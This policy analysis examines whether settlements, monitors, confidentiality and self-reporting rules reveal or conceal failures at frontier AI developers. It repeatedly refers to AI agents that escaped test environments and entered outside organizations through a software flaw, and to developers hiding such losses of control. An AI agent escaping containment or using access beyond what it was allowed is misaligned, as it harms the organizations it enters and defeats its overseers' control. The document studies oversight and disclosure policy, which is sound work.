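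The case for monitors may be stronger in AI, though, because product cycles are short. The finding that their effect disappears when they leave is discouraging if the aim is to reform a company permanently, but an authority that mainly wants to prevent AI agents from escaping over the next three years might accept a temporary reduction in violations. The average DPA or NPA in the study by Gallo and colleagues lasted 30 months, which would cover several generations of models. An 18% to 25% reduction would still be far too small if a single remaining violation could be catastrophic. It is also unclear whether former prosecutors, who often work as monitors, could supervise AI model testing as well as they supervise a bank's compliance department.

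The loss of innovation is also harder to judge in AI. A monitor's delay harms the public if it holds back a useful medical model, but it may be what the settlement intended if the model can break out of its test environment.

There are too few frontier developers to repeat these studies on them. With perhaps half a dozen companies, one unusual case would determine the average. Researchers could learn more by following each developer's incidents over time, as Shimshack and Ward did with the mills, but that requires reports that count the same thing every month. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a monthly count of agents that left their test environments, but none of the frontier AI statutes requires one.

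## Evidence on whether settlement conceals

No one regularly counts escaped agents, so what outsiders know about these failures depends mostly on what companies and authorities choose to release. When a case settles, the public may never learn what happened, because the company admits nothing and the evidence stays in the authority's files. But quiet, lenient settlements can also help the regulator learn about more failures, since companies that fear harsh treatment may not report them and companies that expect leniency have less reason to hide them.

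### Settling without admitting anything

Companies that settle civil cases with American authorities usually admit nothing. When OpenAI settled the hiring case in August 2026, for example, it denied the Justice Department's findings. After such a settlement, the public has the authority's allegations and the company's denial, but no court will decide which is correct.

For more than 50 years the SEC, the financial markets regulator, tried to limit such denials. From 1972 it refused to settle a case involving a sanction unless the defendant promised not to deny the allegations in public. Defendants usually didn't have to admit them, so lawyers called this the "no admit/no deny" policy. The promise didn't cover testimony or other lawsuits, so a company could still contest the same facts in court against its own investors.

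The SEC dropped the policy on 18 May 2026. Its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that if a defendant broke the promise not to deny the allegations, the agency could only ask for the case to be reopened, and it knew of no occasion when it had done so. The SEC also reasoned that social media had blurred the line between public and private statements, and that most other federal agencies, including the Justice Department, had no comparable policy. It said it would not enforce the promises that earlier defendants had made. It can still settle without an admission or negotiate for one.

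The SEC no longer bars defendants who settle from denying its allegations, so an AI company that settles an investor case can immediately call them false. The public probably loses little from this, because the old policy kept defendants quiet without producing any facts, and people who settled under it can now give their side. Bloomberg Government's *SEC 'Gag Rule' Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* reports that lawyers had earlier worried that the SEC might write harsher orders or demand tougher terms if it couldn't prevent denials. If harsher orders are also more detailed, the public will learn more than before.

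### The HSBC monitor's report

The public often learns a good deal from a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) when it is signed, but very little afterwards. In its 2012 DPA, the bank HSBC admitted to a 30-page statement of facts and forfeited $1.256 billion over sanctions violations and weak controls that had let drug traffickers launder about $881 million. It also accepted an independent monitor, whose reports would go to the bank and the government but not to the public.

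Judge John Gleeson approved the deal on condition that he could supervise it, and in April 2015 he ordered the government to give him the monitor's latest report. Hubert Moore, who had filed a complaint about HSBC with a consumer regulator, wrote to ask for a copy. Gleeson treated the letter as a formal request and ordered the release of a redacted version. The government and HSBC appealed. The government had argued that publication would make the monitor less effective and give criminals a "road map" to the weaknesses in the bank's controls.

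They won in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017). The public has a right to see documents that help a court do its job. The judges held that a court has no job to do while a DPA is running, unless there are signs of impropriety, so the report was not one of those documents. The court didn't decide whether secrecy was a good idea or whether someone could get the report under the Freedom of Information Act.

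The Second Circuit had reached the opposite result in 2014 in a case about jails in Erie County, New York. That settlement required outside consultants to file their reports with the court and let the judge order remedies, so the public could read the reports. The parties to a settlement can therefore largely decide, through its terms, whether the public will see what the monitor finds. If California settled with OpenAI in a consent order and the monitor filed reports with the judge, the Erie County reasoning would favour publication, although a California court would apply its own state's rules. A federal DPA modelled on HSBC's would keep the reports private.

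The "road map" argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. The government had told Gleeson in a letter that the monitor thought HSBC was acting in good faith, that progress was in some respects too slow, and that senior managers in one business had not properly cooperated with internal reviews. Those findings would interest the public and would be of little use to money launderers.

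Non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) can hide more than settlements filed in court, because prosecutors file nothing. An unpublished NPA conceals the existence of the case as well as the evidence. Any unpublished NPAs would also be missing from the studies of how often settling companies reoffend.

### What silence is worth

Victims of a failure can bring their own claims, and a company may pay them to keep quiet. In 1988 Xerox paid about $4.75 million, without admitting liability, to settle with two families near its plant in Webster, New York, who said its discharges had made them ill. Xerox had disclosed that a hazardous chemical had leaked into the groundwater but assured residents they faced no long-term health risk. The judge sealed the court records and barred the families from discussing the matter with the media or the public.

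*Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) used this case to introduce a model of bargaining over secrecy. One victim knows that the company may have harmed her. A second victim blames bad luck, and will sue only if the first case draws his attention to the company. A trial always does this, even if the company wins. An open settlement does so less often, and a sealed settlement least often.

Suppose a second lawsuit would cost the company $10 million, including legal fees, and would net the second victim $8 million. The chance that he finds out is 40% after an open settlement and 10% after a sealed one.

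| | Open settlement | Sealed settlement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's expected cost from the second victim** | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million saved |
| **Second victim's expected recovery** | $3.2 million | $0.8 million | $2.4 million lost |

The company will pay the first victim up to $3 million extra for her silence, which leaves the second victim $2.4 million worse off. If the first victim gets the full $3 million, the two together are $600,000 better off because they have avoided some legal costs. This is why Daughety and Reinganum could find that the average victim may gain from secrecy even though later victims lose. For most values in their model, allowing secrecy also led to more settlements. Their follow-up, Daughety and Reinganum (2002), again studied what other victims learn from one victim's case and how the first victim can charge for controlling that information.

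They called the 1999 results suggestive, partly because the model leaves out any continuing danger. For AI that omission matters more than anything else in the model, since a secret that costs a second victim some compensation may also let the same failure happen to a third. Their next model included safety. In *Secrecy and Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (2005) considered a company that learns from customers' complaints how dangerous its product is and then decides whether to replace the technology behind it. If settlements are open, it keeps the old technology when

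θ ≥ μ − t/(NL)

Here θ is the share of customers who use the existing product without harm, μ is the average share for a new technology, t is the cost of replacement, N is the number of customers, and L is the total loss when one of them is harmed. With 10,000 customers, a loss of $100,000 for each one harmed, a replacement cost of $5 million and a μ of 99%, the cutoff for θ is 98.5%, so the company replaces any technology that harms more than 1.5% of its customers.

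When settlements are secret, injured customers can't compare evidence, so fewer of them have a case that would succeed. Customers also can't see how many complaints there are, so they have to guess from the price how safe the product is. Daughety and Reinganum found that average safety is lower under secrecy. But wary customers may also buy less, so a company may prefer openness if it can prove cheaply, through an outside audit, that it isn't hiding anything.

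This last result gives some hope for voluntary openness in AI, but most people harmed by an escaped agent aren't the developer's customers, so they can't punish it by buying less. They may not even know about the intrusion, as was true of two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations about its agents, which makes it much harder to buy one organization's silence and keep the others uninformed.

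Examples from consumer products are harder to interpret than the models. Public Justice (2022), an advocacy group, lists IKEA's Malm dressers, which could tip over onto children. It traces the first reported death to 1989 and says IKEA secretly settled cases in 2008 and 2009. It wrongly claims that everything stayed hidden until 2018, since IKEA and the American product safety regulator announced a recall of about 29 million dressers in June 2016. The early settlements may still have delayed the recall, but the list doesn't show by how long. Legal scholars disagree about other products too. David Luban argued that sealed settlements had kept defects in breast implants, heart valves and pickup trucks hidden, while Arthur Miller argued that in many such cases secrecy hadn't caused further harm.

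Defenders of secrecy also say that it protects trade secrets and personal information, and that many cases would never settle without it. A survey experiment by Bachar (2025) casts some doubt on the claim about settlement. She asked a representative sample of 500 Americans to act as the plaintiff in a dispute over a defective product, and another 500 to do so in a sexual harassment dispute. Participants were more likely to accept a public offer than a confidential one. The experiment doesn't show that a ban on secrecy would leave the number of settlements unchanged, because real plaintiffs have bills to pay and lawyers advising them, and a company may offer more for silence.

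A ban would also be easy to avoid. The law review article *Illuminating Secrecy* points out that a ban couldn't effectively reach settlements made before anyone files a lawsuit, so companies would try to settle before then.

### Whether publicity changes other companies

Other companies get no warning from a settlement that is kept from the public. Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured the effect of such warnings. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when it issued a large penalty. The cutoff was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

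OSHA was far more likely to publicize a $41,000 penalty than a $39,000 one, although the two workplaces were probably about equally dangerous. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry near each of the two. Because the penalties were similar in size, the comparison separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the penalty itself.

After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, other workplaces within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. The effect weakened with distance but extended up to 50 kilometres, and fewer workers were injured or killed, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%, according to the American Economic Association's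 *Regulation by shaming* (2020), so the closest neighbours improved more than they typically would have after an inspection of their own.

Companies responded sharply to the news where unions were strong but did not improve at all where they were weak. Johnson told an audience in 2022 that press releases also had more effect in areas with healthy local newspapers. Employers probably feared their own workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions.

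If this is right, we shouldn't expect publicizing a settlement with a frontier developer to bring a 73% improvement. An AI company's employees usually aren't the people its escaped agents harm, and few of them belong to a union. But skilled researchers are scarce and can threaten to leave, which gives them some of the same leverage. Customers may have some too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicized the supplier's violations, and a large business could drop an AI developer as quickly. The study also suggests that a settlement can deter much more if the authority announces it in detail than if it says nothing, even when the payment is the same.

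### What the alternative would reveal

Most cases would never reach the full public trial that critics often compare with a settlement. If an authority can't settle, it may drop the case and publish nothing. A court may also end the case on a point of law. The Rome court annulled the Italian fine on OpenAI without examining whether the company had violated anyone's privacy. A California judge could similarly rule that a hacked company isn't a public nuisance, and the public would learn nothing about what OpenAI's staff knew in May.

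A good settlement can make important facts public. HSBC's agreement included 30 pages of admitted facts and barred the bank from contradicting them. A consent order with the FTC comes with a published complaint. If a monitor's reports are public, they can describe what happened after the settlement, which a trial about past conduct might never cover. A settlement can also come out within months, while other developers are still running similar tests. The same facts would be much less useful to them after four years of litigation.

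However, both sides negotiate an agreed statement. Prosecutors need only the facts that support the charge, and the company's lawyers will try to remove any that would help other plaintiffs. A statement about the Hugging Face attack that began on 7 July would be accurate and detailed but would leave out the warnings in May.

California's suit against OpenAI shows that the timing of a settlement can affect what the public learns. According to NPR, the complaint revealed that OpenAI had admitted to more losses of control than outside researchers had independently discovered. If the two sides had settled quietly in October, the public might still not know about them.

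### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Publishing everything would help the public only if regulators found out about violations. A small discount for companies that confess reduces deterrence only slightly. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that such a discount also means the regulator doesn't have to detect the companies that confess, and that those companies face a known sanction instead of an uncertain one.

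Suppose that 100 of 500 companies have broken a rule, and the regulator doesn't know which ones. It investigates one company in five, at a cost of $1 million each, and fines every violator it finds $50 million. Each violator's expected fine is therefore $10 million. The regulator now offers a fixed fine of $9.9 million to any company that confesses. All 100 violators accept, because this is slightly less than their expected fine. The regulator still investigates one in five of the remaining 400 companies, but it spends $80 million instead of $100 million. It also learns of all 100 violations instead of about 20.

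The discount for confessing can be neither too small nor too large. If confessing cost $15 million, no company would do it. If it cost $2 million and the violation was worth $5 million, companies would break the rule and then confess. The regulator also has to keep investigating companies that don't confess, or they could stay silent without risking a penalty.

A company may report less to an authority that makes reports public. Suppose that news of the violation would cost the company another $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Confessing would then cost $12.9 million, while staying silent would cost one-fifth of $53 million, or $10.6 million, so the company would stay silent. The regulator could persuade it to report by keeping the report confidential or by cutting the fine further.

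The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy lowers punitive fines for companies that find their own violations and promptly disclose and correct them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement resources away from these companies, which makes a fall in recorded violations weaker evidence of better compliance, because fewer inspections find fewer problems. But an earlier version of the research also found fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, though only at facilities with clean records.

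Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, were more skeptical of the policy. They compared the violations that companies disclosed with those found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more often a breach of a reporting rule. Both findings can be true, because a careful company may disclose late paperwork and also pollute less, while a careless one does not disclose its serious violations. Regulators should welcome such disclosures but keep inspecting the companies that make them, especially those with poor records.

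The Justice Department's credit for self-reporting creates a similar incentive in criminal cases. The more precisely a company can predict the benefit, the closer the incentive is to the one in Kaplow and Shavell's model. If its lawyers can't estimate the consequences of confessing, the company has a good reason to wait.

### Confidential reports of AI incidents

California already keeps incident reports under SB 53 secret and publishes only anonymized totals, which in theory should encourage reporting. But the duty covers few events, and the penalty for hiding a reportable incident is at most $1 million. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected penalty for staying silent is at most $100,000. No discount on the penalty would persuade a company to report if it expects reporting to cost more than that.

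In the EU, developers also report to the regulator instead of the public. The Commission still learned of some cases from the press rather than from developers, although some of those may not have been serious enough to require a report.

A regulator that receives such reports must then decide what to release. Morten, writing about secrets held by federal agencies, describes regulators that hold commercially valuable safety information. Publishing it can anger the company, discourage others from sharing and perhaps expose the agency to a lawsuit, but withholding it can leave the public unaware of a danger. Publishing a precise account of how an AI agent broke out could also help someone else attack the same software.

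Other developers lose the most from silence. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a flaw in another company's software. If five rival developers use the same software, and each has a one-in-ten chance that its own agents will find the flaw and do $40 million of damage, their combined expected loss is $20 million unless someone warns them. The developer that knows about the flaw might lose $5 million from bad publicity if it warns them, so it has a financial reason to keep quiet, even though a warning would save its rivals four times as much. An anonymized total published months later doesn't help them because it doesn't identify the flaw they need to fix.

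Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes lessons from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. Removing names makes a pilot hard to identify among many thousands, but with half a dozen frontier developers, anyone in the industry could probably guess which company had the incident. The published lessons would therefore have to be less detailed, or the leniency more generous.

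### Audits and safe harbours

Outside auditors could find failures that a company hasn't noticed or doesn't want to report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent experts deep access to developers' confidential information, including staff interviews and records of how the company makes safety decisions. The audits would cover models used only internally, and a serious incident would trigger a new review. They write that developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

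The proposal by Brundage and colleagues includes a safe harbour that would protect good-faith safety research and auditing from liability, but only if the auditors follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which someone suffers harm and nobody is responsible for it.

An auditor who tests a developer's barriers may need assurance that nobody will sue for the attempt, while the developer will care more about what happens to the findings. A legislature could bar authorities from using an audit report as evidence, which would encourage candid audits but might let a company hide a serious failure by having an auditor discover it. Authorities could still use the evidence if the legislature instead lowered the penalty for whatever the audit uncovers, on condition that the company reports and fixes it within a set time. Toffel and Short's early results suggest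 limiting this discount to developers without a record of similar failures.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies publish summarized or redacted reports and give the full versions to their boards and sometimes to regulators. Someone outside the company should approve the redactions, because a company that edits its own report can remove findings that are embarrassing but not dangerous to publish.

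### Terms that reveal more without helping attackers

A settlement with a frontier developer could sort information by who needs it and how soon.

| Information | The public | The authority and monitor | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened, and which teams knew** | Agreed statement, published at signing | All the evidence | The public statement |
| **Agents that left a test environment** | Monthly count, with a fixed definition | A record of every case | The monthly count |
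| **How the agents got out** | After the software maker has fixed the flaw | Immediately | Confidential warning within days |
| **The monitor's findings** | Summary every six months | Full report | The summary |
| **Detailed design of safeguards** | Not published | Full access | Not shared |

Computer security researchers already delay publication in this way. They commonly tell a software maker about a flaw privately and give it about 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing the details. A settlement needs a similar deadline, because a developer could otherwise keep calling information sensitive long after the danger had passed.

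The agreed statement should begin with the first warning sign rather than the attack. In a civil case, the monitor should file the summaries with the court, and the judge should be able to enforce the agreement, as in Erie County. To remove anything from a summary, the company should have to convince the judge or the authority that publishing it would help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret. The company should also have to promise not to buy silence from the organizations its agents entered.

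The settlement could discourage the developer from hiding new incidents by setting one payment for an escape that it reports within five days and a much larger one for an escape that it conceals. If those payments were $2 million and $50 million, a developer with a 10% chance of being discovered would expect concealment to cost $5 million, and would report. If the chance fell to 3%, the expected cost would be $1.5 million, and concealment would be cheaper than reporting. The monitor would therefore need to check the agents' logs at random, often enough to keep the chance of discovery well above the break-even point of 4%.
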